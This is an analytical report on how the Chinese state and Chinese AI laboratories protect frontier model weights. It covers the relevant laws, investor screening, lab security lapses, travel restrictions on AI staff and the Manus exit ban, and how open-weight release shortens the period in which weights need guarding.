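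Many official warnings about "AI security" have little to do with weights. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security, so a campaign under that name may concern political content, fraud or loss of control over an AI system. In a typical example from June 2026, reported in Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*, the MSS warned about "AI relay platforms", which resell access to many companies' models and sometimes sell their users' data. The warning protects customers but does not help developers secure their unpublished weights.

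The Chinese state also protects developers by prosecuting trade-secret theft. The Record's *Chinese prosecutors raise alarm about growth of domestic IP theft* gives official figures of more than 1,200 trade-secret cases from 2021 through 2024, or about 300 a year, and 232 in the first 11 months of 2025, a yearly rate of about 250. These figures don't obviously support the prosecutors' statement that they are stepping up enforcement, although the recent cases may be larger. The figures also cover every industry. Prosecution may deter insiders, but it cannot retrieve a stolen file.

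Evidence of direct help is much harder to find. There seem to be no well-documented public cases of the MSS, the police or a local government securing a private AI laboratory's systems or paying for the work. Such help may still exist, since Chinese agencies would have good reasons to keep it secret. There also seems to be no publicly known Chinese counterpart to the secure government data centres that IFP proposes for the United States.

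If a government agency helped defend DeepSeek against the cyberattacks of January 2025, it did not say so publicly. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model had just made it famous, announced on 27 January that it was responding to "large-scale malicious attacks" and would limit new registrations. The disruption lasted several days. Two commercial security companies, NSFOCUS and XLab, published the analyses. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reports NSFOCUS's findings, and Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) quotes XLab. The attackers flooded the service with traffic, which can take it offline but does not copy any weights.

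China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about protection largely as work still to do. In a September 2026 article, he called on China to "accelerate the establishment" of a system for controlling AI security risks (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* adds that Chen wanted an AI security supervision platform and regular guidance for companies and government departments. Guidance is useful, especially to a small company without its own intelligence analysts, but it costs far less to provide than engineers or buildings.

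Chinese developers receive public money, though apparently not specifically for protecting weights. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025), the authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, listed an investment partnership behind the company as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023. That status brings lower taxes and research subsidies. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies hold it, so Radio Free Asia goes too far in taking it as a sign of support at the highest level. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) places DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, in a heavily subsidised innovation district in Hangzhou. Companies can spend the money they save through such support on chips as easily as on security.

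### Which Chinese laws could cover weights

The rules most likely to apply to a laboratory's servers are those of the Ministry of Public Security's graded protection scheme for cybersecurity. Under China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017, every organisation that operates a network must place each of its systems in one of five grades, based on the harm that would result if the system were damaged. Grade 3 covers systems whose failure would harm national security or seriously harm public order. Operators register systems of grade 2 and above with the police, and an accredited assessor tests grade 3 systems every year.

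These grades depend on the damage a failure would cause, whereas RAND's security levels depend on the attacker, so a grade 3 certificate does not show that a laboratory has reached SL3. The scheme covers the servers whether or not anyone has decided that weights are sensitive, which makes it hard for a developer to avoid. The main technical standard dates from 2019 and concerns information systems in general. At grade 3 it requires sensible basics such as two-factor authentication, but it was not designed around the theft of a single, very valuable file.

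The Data Security Law of 2021 covers model weights because it defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. Anyone who handles data must have a security management system, train staff, take technical precautions and report incidents to the authorities. Holders of "important data" must also name a person responsible for security and send regular risk assessments to the government. The law sets still stricter rules for "national core data", which bears on national security or the lifelines of the economy.

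How much this law requires of an AI developer depends on whether officials classify frontier weights as important or core data. The criteria are broad enough to include weights, but no public catalogue seems to list them by name. A company that neglects its general duties and suffers a large leak faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $300,000), and the maximum for violating the rules on core data is 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). These fines are small compared with the value of a frontier model, so they add little incentive for a developer that already fears losing its model. However, the law also allows officials to close a business or revoke its licence.

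The State Secrets Law is much stricter, but it applies only once an authorised body has classified something. Its latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. State secrets can include scientific and technical information, and companies can hold them. In a case that the MSS publicised in April 2026, a manager at a Chinese rare-earth company took bribes and passed on seven state secrets, according to Global Times. Staff who handle state secrets need approval to travel abroad and remain under restrictions after they leave the job.

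Classifying model weights as state secrets would fit badly with the way Chinese AI companies do business. The law forbids connecting systems that hold state secrets to the internet without state-prescribed protection, and a company cannot publish a classified weight file. Officials could classify a model that a company adapts for the armed forces. Classifying a company's main commercial model, however, would end its open release and probably most of its sales, and this lost business would be the largest part of the developer's burden.

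The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, mostly concerns people who steal information (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国反间谍法*, 2023). Article 4 defines espionage to include stealing or illegally providing documents and data "related to national security and interests" for foreign organisations, even if the material is unclassified. This could cover model weights. The article also treats cyberattacks by spy organisations as espionage when they target state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, critical information infrastructure or similar targets, but a private AI company is not clearly on that list. Officials may see a gap. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that in July 2026 ministries were discussing whether to treat AI theft as a national-security offence.

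The law also lets state security agencies designate "key units", which must assign staff to counter-espionage and tighten their checks on employees. A designated laboratory would have duties similar to some of those in the SL5 Task Force's draft. Whether any private AI laboratory has been designated does not appear to be public.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017, the Chinese statute that foreign critics cite most often, obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work and to keep that work secret. It does not require a company to protect anything of its own. Intelligence officers with approval may enter restricted premises and consult or take relevant files. They must also respect lawful rights, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty to cooperate extends. The law matters for model weights because it gives the government a way into a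 developer's systems.

China also requires a government security review and registration before a company launches an AI service for the public (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The review concerns the service people will use, so a developer with a well-behaved chatbot can pass it even if the model's weights are poorly guarded.

These duties cost the company money and staff time, and none comes with a known budget. A large company such as Alibaba, which already runs a cloud business, would probably meet most of them anyway. The burden is greater for a laboratory the size of DeepSeek, which had about 130 employees in early 2025. If compliance took five full-time people at each company, that would be nearly 4 per cent of DeepSeek's staff but a negligible share of Alibaba's.

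### Who may invest in DeepSeek

The best-known report of state control over a Chinese laboratory is The Information's March 2025 article *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. It reported that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the situation. Three others described limits on foreign travel by some research staff, which the article said the company's executives had imposed.

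Several outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it, so the account of the screening still depends on those two people. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* stressed that the origin of the restrictions was unclear. Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) went further than the original report, stating that the government now had a say in who was allowed to invest. Screening people before a meeting lets officials keep investors out, but the original report did not establish that they had turned anyone away.

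It is nonetheless plausible, because many people wanted a stake in DeepSeek then. In February 2025, Reuters relayed a report from The Information that Alibaba and Chinese state funds were interested in investing (Varghese, 2025, *Alibaba, Chinese state funds interested in investing in DeepSeek, The Information reports*). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was telling associates that he was in no hurry to take outside money, according to Mint's *Investors Want a Piece of DeepSeek. Its Founder Says Not Now* (2025).

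Screening investors can give weights some protection. A prospective investor may ask to see technical plans, speak to researchers or take a board seat, and a foreign intelligence service could use a fund as cover. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment can similarly block foreign stakes in sensitive companies. The reported Zhejiang screening was broader, since it covered any potential investor, including Chinese ones, and took place before a first conversation. Such broad screening also lets officials favour investors for reasons unrelated to espionage.

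The screening probably did DeepSeek little harm in 2025, since Liang did not want the money. A start-up that had to raise capital every year would suffer more from losing a foreign fund or waiting three months for a meeting. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to two people who spoke to The Information. The Information also reported that investors had to accept a five-year ban on selling their shares. If officials were still screening investors, they did not prevent DeepSeek from raising that sum.

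Webster has little doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that officials have so far found the risk of open release acceptable. A ban would give every affected company more to protect and require it to keep its weights secret for longer, so the state would add to the companies' burden even if it also provided some of their security.

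### How well Chinese laboratories protect themselves

State backing secures a laboratory only if it changes how the laboratory runs its systems, and the little public evidence on this is unfavorable. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for the company's software, and anyone who found it could take full control of it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem.

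Wiz did not report finding any weights in the database. An intruder might still have used the keys and technical details to move further into the company's systems, so the exposure matters beyond users' privacy. Leaving a database unprotected is also a very basic mistake that a developer that had fully reached SL2 should not have made.

The exposure was a single mistake, so it cannot establish the general standard of security at DeepSeek, let alone at Alibaba or Moonshot. It also dates from the week DeepSeek became famous, before the reports of official screening, so it shows how the company protected its systems when it was little known, but not whether state attention later improved that protection.

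Other figures cover the organisations that use Chinese models. The MSS warned in the spring of 2025 that nearly 90 per cent of privately deployed AI servers in China lacked adequate protection, according to MLex's *China urges stronger security for AI models* (2025). The number probably comes from the Chinese security company QiAnXin (2025), which had found that 88.9 per cent of privately deployed models were reachable from the internet without a login. Outsiders could use them freely and in some cases delete the model files. Many of these servers presumably ran DeepSeek's published weights, which anyone can download and so nobody needs to steal. QiAnXin also sells protection against the problem it measured. Still, the finding suggests that neglect of security is widespread in China despite the government's warnings and laws.

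Formal assessments of Chinese AI companies mostly examine how their models behave:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found mixed results on safeguards and security for a model from the Beijing company Z.ai.
- A Chinese state institute, CAICT, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai's former name) in July 2025 and put nine of them at medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that the institute anonymised most of its reported results.
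- The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) assessed the security vulnerabilities of systems from seven leading Chinese developers, and was chiefly concerned with the danger to those who adopt them.

These tests measure how easily users can trick a model into giving dangerous answers, not how well its server is guarded, so they provide almost no information about weight theft. There seems to be no public estimate of Chinese laboratories' security levels, even one as informal as Thiergart's for American companies, so anyone who ranks the two countries' laboratories by security is mostly guessing. The known evidence does not support the idea that state backing has made Chinese laboratories hard to break into.

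### The state as another way to the weights

A government that can inspect a developer's systems may also make them less secure. If an agency obtains a copy of an unreleased model for testing or intelligence work, a thief has two places to attack, and the developer controls only one. For this reason, RAND's 2024 report recommends keeping weights on as few systems as possible.

Inspection can create a risk even if no official accesses the weights. A company that registers a system at grade 3 of the protection scheme has to give the police a diagram of its network, a description of its defences and a list of its security products. These files would be very useful to an attacker planning to break into the company's network. The assessors who test the system also learn about its weak points, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of them.

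Chinese agencies have had serious leaks of their own. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be records on a billion people from a Shanghai police database. Martin mentions leaked technical documents that seemed to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries. According to Greitens, shortly before Xi Jinping came to power the authorities reportedly broke up a large network of American informants, some of whom worked inside the MSS. The ministry has since undergone purges and reorganisation, so it may be harder to penetrate now, but it would be an early target for foreign intelligence services.

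Government help can still be worth having. For example, a laboratory might face a 6 per cent yearly chance of theft, which state protection would cut to 3 per cent, but an agency would keep a copy of the weights in return. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of getting the agency's copy, the combined risk is about 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.97 × 0.98). If the agency is careless and that chance is 4 per cent, the combined risk is about 6.9 per cent. The laboratory is safer with state help only if the chance of theft from the agency is below about 3.1 per cent.

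There seems to be no public evidence that a Chinese agency has taken a private developer's unreleased weights. A developer might not regard a government copy as theft unless officials passed it to a competitor or lost it. American developers also face some of this risk when they give federal testers early access to a model, but vetting before release was voluntary under the June 2026 executive order. A Chinese company would find it hard to refuse an intelligence service that invoked the 2017 law, which would also require the company to keep the request secret.

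## What do China's travel restrictions on AI staff protect, and what do they cost?

China's travel restrictions protect engineers' know-how more than model weights, and the engineers bear most of the burden. The best-documented restriction is a regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, that lets the government bar people who have broken technology-export rules from leaving the country. Anonymous sources say that a second, broader measure requires selected staff at private AI companies, and some of their relatives, to get official approval before they travel.

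### From advice to official approval

The Chinese government has for years restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. State-owned companies commonly keep their senior executives' passports. The government did not usually extend such restrictions to private companies, where most of China's leading AI engineers made their names after the release of ChatGPT.

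In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Its unnamed sources described this as advice rather than a ban. NDTV attributed the advice to concern about leaks of trade secrets.

The Information reported the same month that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave China without approval. NDTV repeated the story using the word "confiscated", which suggests an official seizure, but the original article described a company rule.

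Song and Guan (2026), lawyers writing for the Chinese firm Han Kun, legally distinguish an employer's approval rules and custody of documents from an exit ban. Only a government authority can impose an exit ban, and immigration officers enforce it at the border. An engineer whose employer holds their passport may not be on any border list, but still cannot board an international flight.

Bloomberg's May 2026 article was the first in this sequence to report that government agencies themselves were requiring AI staff to get approval for travel. It said people doing strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to go abroad. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily have to wait for an answer. Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country rather than by seniority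 or employer, and had informed a mix of founders, researchers and executives. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the rule would cover.

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had extended the requirement to some families. According to the article, which Business Standard carried as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips. Two of the unnamed sources said government departments had already notified several people, and officials planned to add more names over time. It was unclear whether every listed person's family had to comply.

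Both reports say staff must ask permission, and Bloomberg called the family rule "not an outright ban". The practical difference depends on how often officials refuse. If they approve 95 per cent of requests within a week, the rule is mostly a nuisance, but a high refusal rate would make it effectively a ban. No refusal rate appears to be public.

The evidence for the approval system is weaker than the amount of coverage suggests. The reports name no affected person, cite no document and identify no law behind the requirement. Bloomberg published both the May and September articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first, and other outlets mostly repeated Bloomberg's account. China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg for either article, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded in May. The reports are still plausible, because they describe a practice familiar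 at state companies being extended to the private sector.

### What the September 2026 regulation allows

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its new regulation on exit and entry on 31 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced that Premier Li Qiang had signed it. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows exit bans on Chinese citizens in three situations:

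- After administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally, a ban can last from six months to three years.
- After unlawful activity abroad that harms national security and interests, a ban can last from six months to three years from the person's return.
- After a violation of export-control or technology-trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security, a ban has no fixed term.

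The rule on technology violations is the most likely to affect AI staff. It sets no time limit, so a ban could in principle continue after everything an engineer knows has lost its commercial value.

Song and Guan stress that officials may not impose such a ban because of someone's occupation or employer alone. The person must have broken a rule in a way that creates a possible danger. The National Immigration Administration said in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that the rules would not disrupt ordinary tourism, study or business trips. CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* opens by describing a ban on citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security", which makes the rule sound broader than it is.

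CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on trade controls, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on anyone who may threaten national security, even without an export-control violation. The article's wording on technology supports Song and Guan's narrower reading. Under either reading, an engineer who has broken no export rule could still be banned from leaving, because the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013, already lets State Council departments stop a citizen who they believe may endanger national security or interests.

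The requirement of a violation also protects staff only to the extent that they can tell what counts as one. Song and Guan advise technology companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. If a conversation can, a researcher might commit a violation by explaining a controlled training method on a video call from Hangzhou. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warned that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily. In his view, outsiders will learn the extent of the power only when the government uses it. There seems to be no public case yet of a ban on an AI engineer under the new rule.

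Article 6 requires the authorities to give a banned person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress. They may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily invoke that exception in a case about sensitive technology, and the banned person would then struggle to challenge the decision without knowing the reasons for it.

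The technology rule does not explain the approval system Bloomberg described. Listed engineers need permission even though nobody accuses them of a violation, and a spouse or child who needs it may never have handled any technology. Bloomberg treats the approval system and the rule as separate measures. The approval system may rest on unpublished instructions or on the pressure officials can put on a company.

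### Manus and the use of an exit ban

The clearest reported use of an exit ban in the AI industry came before the new regulation. Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots, became famous in 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human help. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that the company then moved from China to Singapore, drastically cut its Chinese team and stopped serving customers in China. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion, but neither company published the final terms.

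In March 2026 Chinese officials summoned Manus's founders to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). The restriction applied to two co-founders, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, which also cites the Financial Times. On 27 April China's economic planning agency announced that the government had prohibited Meta's purchase of the company and ordered the parties to undo it.

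The Financial Times reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban, and Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again. On 8 October, Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that the founder, Xiao Hong, was free to leave China and that the company had raised more than $500 million. He had apparently been unable to leave for five to seven months. The account of the travel ban comes from the press, unlike the order against the sale, which is an official public decision.

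The timing suggests that officials used the ban as leverage. Manus had put its business partly beyond China's reach by moving to Singapore, but its founders answered the summons and then could not leave China until the company had separated from Meta or was about to. An exit ban can therefore help a government control a company that has moved abroad.

The Manus case provides less evidence about the protection of weights, because Manus was known for its agent rather than for a frontier model of its own, and the dispute was about a sale, not a theft. Bloomberg's sources also said that the approval system for AI staff was not necessarily connected with Manus. China has since proposed export controls on large language models and agents, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). These controls could give officials another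 way to stop such a sale.

### What travel controls can and cannot stop

The strongest security argument for travel controls is that they stop know-how from leaving China. An engineer who has worked on several large training runs knows which methods failed, which companies seldom publish. This knowledge also stays useful for longer than a stolen weight file. Asia Times (2026) presents the September regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking it.

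Foreign employers have good reasons to recruit China's AI staff. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that American companies were offering "sport star salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars". A recruiter can still make an offer by telephone, but travel restrictions can stop an engineer from moving to California to take the job.

Travel controls also keep staff away from foreign governments, whose intelligence officers can approach an engineer more safely outside China. Border officers may search a laptop or question its owner. A government can also detain a traveller, as Canada did in December 2018 when it arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at America's request. She could not return to China for almost three years. Her case concerned alleged bank fraud, but it showed Chinese executives that they could be arrested abroad.

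Bloomberg's reports do not explain why officials added families to the system. One likely reason is that an engineer allowed to take a short trip abroad is less likely to stay there if a spouse and children are still in China. Relatives abroad are also easier for a foreign agency to threaten or befriend.

Travel restrictions do not stop an intruder from breaking into a company's servers from another country, or an employee inside China from sending documents abroad, talking to a foreign visitor or helping an intruder. These routes matter most for weights, because a thief can copy the file over a network without anyone crossing a border. An insider could also put two terabytes on a pocket-sized drive, and a friend could carry it abroad even if the insider were barred from travelling. Limits on access and on outgoing data protect against these thefts much better.

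RAND's scale for protecting algorithmic insights also includes strict travel rules. China's restrictions make sense even at DeepSeek, which publishes its main models' weights, because its engineers know about unfinished work and methods that its papers do not describe.

### What staff and companies lose

The approval system takes away some of employees' control over their lives. A listed researcher may miss a conference because permission arrives late, or give up a holiday or a visit to a sick parent overseas. The family rule imposes the same uncertainty on people who never chose to work in AI. Officials have a reason to refuse doubtful requests, because they may have to answer for approving a trip from which an engineer never returns but face no penalty for wrongly refusing one.

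When staff can't travel abroad, their companies lose some of what they would have learned there. Researchers can read papers at home, but at conferences they also hear about failed experiments, meet possible recruits and find out what competitors consider important. A restriction that keeps a company's methods secret also keeps its researchers out of conversations where they might have learned more than they revealed. This loss is larger for a company that is trying to catch up.

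The September regulation adds some paperwork. Song and Guan recommend that technology companies classify travelling staff by how sensitive their work is, keep written records and set clear limits on what each person may discuss. They also advise a review before an employee joins a foreign competitor or takes a long-term post overseas. A large company can assign these checks to its compliance department, while a start-up's founders may have to do them themselves.

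Most published claims about hiring and retention are predictions. Bloomberg warned in May 2026 that the curbs could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep staff, and could push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Officials reportedly restrict people's travel once their work becomes important, so young engineers who want to keep the option of a foreign career have to leave before then, and their companies lose future experts. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, quoted Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent.

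The restrictions may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home. Walsh said that China had done a "very good job" of attracting them, but that their trips might now be "one way journeys". Several figures from before the approval system show how many people could be affected:

- More than 90 per cent of Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* puts the figure for more recent graduates at about 83 per cent as of 2023.
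- The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left to work for Chinese ones.

According to the Stanford figures, the share of Chinese graduates who leave the United States within a few years rose from under 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. If even part of that rise were reversed, China would lose many scientists, though not everyone who leaves the United States goes to China. The Carnegie figures show that most of the leading researchers China might hope to win back have stayed in the United States so far.

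Whether the controls keep more talent in China than they drive away depends on how many engineers they stop from leaving and how many recruits they deter from coming. A company might lose four senior engineers a year to foreign employers and recruit twelve people a year from overseas. If the approval system prevents three of the four departures but deters a quarter of the recruits, the company keeps three people and loses three. If it deters more recruits than that, the company has fewer staff than it would have had without the controls. Even if the numbers are equal, the company may be worse off, because an engineer who stays only because officials refused permission to leave may not work as well as one who chose to come.

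DeepSeek is probably less exposed to this loss than many other companies. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned. A company that hires mainly from Chinese universities depends less on researchers returning from abroad, but it still has to persuade Chinese graduates to accept work that may take away their freedom to travel.

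The best available evidence of the restrictions' effects comes from interviews. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, published in late 2026, reports that several new arrivals in Singapore said one reason not to go back was that the travel restrictions had been extended to relatives. One said, "It's suffocating there." The article also reports that founders were still moving abroad, but more discreetly. Some started companies in Singapore with little more than an idea and gave up the grants and subsidies available in China.

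These accounts suggest that the restrictions influence some people's decisions, but they don't establish how many. The people interviewed had already left, and they cited press reports of the family rule, so their remarks do not confirm that the rule exists in the form Bloomberg described. They also had other reasons to go. The same article describes a severe price war in China and says the managers of one Singapore company thought their company would be worth 10 to 15 times more in America. Nobody seems to have published a count of resignations, rejected job offers or missed conferences since May 2026, and the family rule is too recent to have affected many careers.

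### Why American companies cannot do the same

A private American laboratory cannot stop a citizen from leaving the country. It can require notice of foreign travel, as the SL5 draft does for sensitive positions, dismiss an employee who refuses, and sue one who takes trade secrets. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an employer generally cannot enforce a contract that forbids staff to join a competitor, so it has to give its engineers reasons to stay.

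The federal government has more power. American regulations let the State Department refuse a passport if someone's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The Global Times article on the exit rules cites this power and a similar Australian one to argue that criticism of China's regulation reflects a double standard. The argument is somewhat persuasive for bans on individuals who have broken specific rules. It does not cover the reported approval list, because no American agency is known to require AI engineers at private companies to ask permission for personal trips abroad.

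Some of the foreign staff American laboratories rely on also hesitate to travel. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a New York Times article, reports that Chinese researchers in the United States worry that the authorities will not let them back in. They may miss the same conferences as an engineer in Hangzhou whose travel China restricts. But American immigration policy does not keep their knowledge in the country, because they remain free to leave for good, and it may encourage them to do so.

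The difference in legal powers also changes who pays to keep a researcher. Suppose a Hangzhou company pays a researcher $500,000 a year and a Californian competitor offers $2 million. If the researcher is free to go and cares only about pay, the Hangzhou company must pay another $1.5 million a year to match the offer. If officials refuse permission to leave, it can keep paying $500,000. The researcher loses $1.5 million a year, but the company records no security expense. It may even save money, because an employee who cannot take a foreign job has less leverage to ask for a raise.

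Part of that cost may later fall on the company. Graduates who expect to lose their freedom to travel can ask for higher pay, choose another industry or leave China before anyone puts them on a restricted list. The company then has to pay more for the same staff or manage with less capable ones, but it would record this as wages or slower progress rather than as a security cost.

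## How much does publishing the weights leave for an attacker to steal?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody has a reason to steal that file, but the company still has training data, methods and an unfinished next model to protect. The Chinese developers that publish their weights usually do so within weeks of first selling a model. They would therefore lose less from a theft than a closed developer would, and can reasonably settle for weaker protection, though the same level of protection would cost them no less.

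A simple argument goes further and concludes that openness removes the burden altogether:

1. Nobody can steal a file that its owner gives away.
2. Most leading Chinese laboratories give away the weights of their best models.
3. Those laboratories therefore do not have to pay for guarding weights.

The first premise is true only from the day of publication. The conclusion also leaves out important closed Chinese models and everything a company withholds when it publishes the weights.

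### Chinese models that stay closed

Some large Chinese companies do not publish their best models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has not released the weights of the main models in its chatbot Doubao. About 380 million people use Doubao each month, according to 80,000 Hours, so one of China's most popular AI products runs on weights that an attacker would have to steal.

Baidu launched its ERNIE 5.0 model as a closed service in November 2025. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, but in 2025 it sold the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Moonshot, however, lets anyone download its Kimi K3, even though it is in the same size class as ERNIE 5.0. According to ChinaTalk (2026), they are two of only four Chinese models since mid-2024 with at least two trillion parameters (individual weights).

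ByteDance and Baidu have the same kind of reason to guard their weights as OpenAI, although theirs may be worth less. The argument that publishing weights leaves less to steal fits DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai much better.

### From first sale to publication

Even these three companies often sell a model before they publish it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3*, 2026). At first, customers could use it only through Moonshot's apps and programming interface, which cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (InfoCity, *В Китае выпустили крупнейшую в мире открытую ИИ-модель Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot had promised to publish the weights within the month, and it released them on 27 July (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026).

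Z.ai has also given subscribers access to models before publishing the weights. Subscribers got GLM-5.2 three days before the weights were published on 16 June, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026). They got GLM-5.3 two weeks before its weights, according to dates from the American standards agency NIST reported in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). DeepSeek (2026), by contrast, put its V4 Preview online and published the weights on the same day.

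| Model | First service (2026) | Weights published (2026) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Preview | 24 April | 24 April | None |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 28 August | About 14 days |

DeepSeek did not repeat its same-day release of the weights with the final version of V4-Pro in August. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, found the model on sale through an API on 12 August but could not confirm whether DeepSeek would publish the weights. He later added that they had appeared, but gave no date. Until then, customers and competitors could not be sure that DeepSeek would publish them at all.

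The gaps in the table do not include the time a company holds a finished model before launch. How long Moonshot or Z.ai held theirs does not seem to be public.

A closed model's weights stay secret throughout its commercial life, but they lose much of their value to a thief once an equally good model is free to download. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2 came out about four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so stolen Opus weights could have given a thief an advantage on those tasks for about that long. The advantage would last longer on any task where GLM-5.2 was still worse.

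A calculation with invented values shows how the expected loss from theft depends on the length of the secrecy period. Suppose a theft costs a developer $10 million for each day of exclusive use it loses, and the chance of a successful theft is 10 per cent a year, or about 0.027 per cent a day. A longer secrecy period gives a thief more days in which to succeed and increases the average number of exclusive days lost in a theft. The expected loss is therefore roughly the daily chance × the daily loss × T²/2, where T is the length of the period in days. Doubling the period quadruples the expected loss.

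The expected loss is about $166,000 for a period of 11 days, as with Kimi K3, and $19.7 million for 120 days, roughly the time it took for a free substitute for Opus 4.6 to appear. The second period is 11 times as long, but its expected loss is 119 times as large.

That ratio falls sharply, to about 13, if both companies also hold the finished model for 30 days before anyone can use it. The expected loss is then $2.3 million for the company that publishes its weights and $30.8 million for the closed one. Both calculations assume that a day of exclusive use is worth the same to each company. It is probably worth more to the leading American developers, which earn more from their models, so the true difference may be larger.

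### Why a short secrecy period does not make protection cheap

Security costs do not shrink in proportion to the secrecy period, because a company still has to pay for staff vetting and a closed network even if it keeps its weights secret for only 11 days. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 about 73 days later. For 14 of those days, it was selling a model whose weights it had not published. If it also held the finished model for 30 days before the launch, it had valuable secret weights for 44 of the 73 days, or 60 per cent. It would also have had partly trained versions before that.

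The time an attack takes also makes protection more worthwhile for weights that are never published. On RAND's scale, the outside operations that SL3 and higher levels guard against take at least several months. An attacker who began one on the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3 could not have expected to finish before the weights were published. An attacker interested in Moonshot would instead look for lasting access to its network, which would expose each new model in turn and much else.

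Publishing its weights reduces what a company loses from weak security, but doesn't reduce the price of strong security. A company that publishes can rationally save money by choosing a lower level of security than a closed competitor. Low security spending in its accounts could reflect either that choice or neglect.

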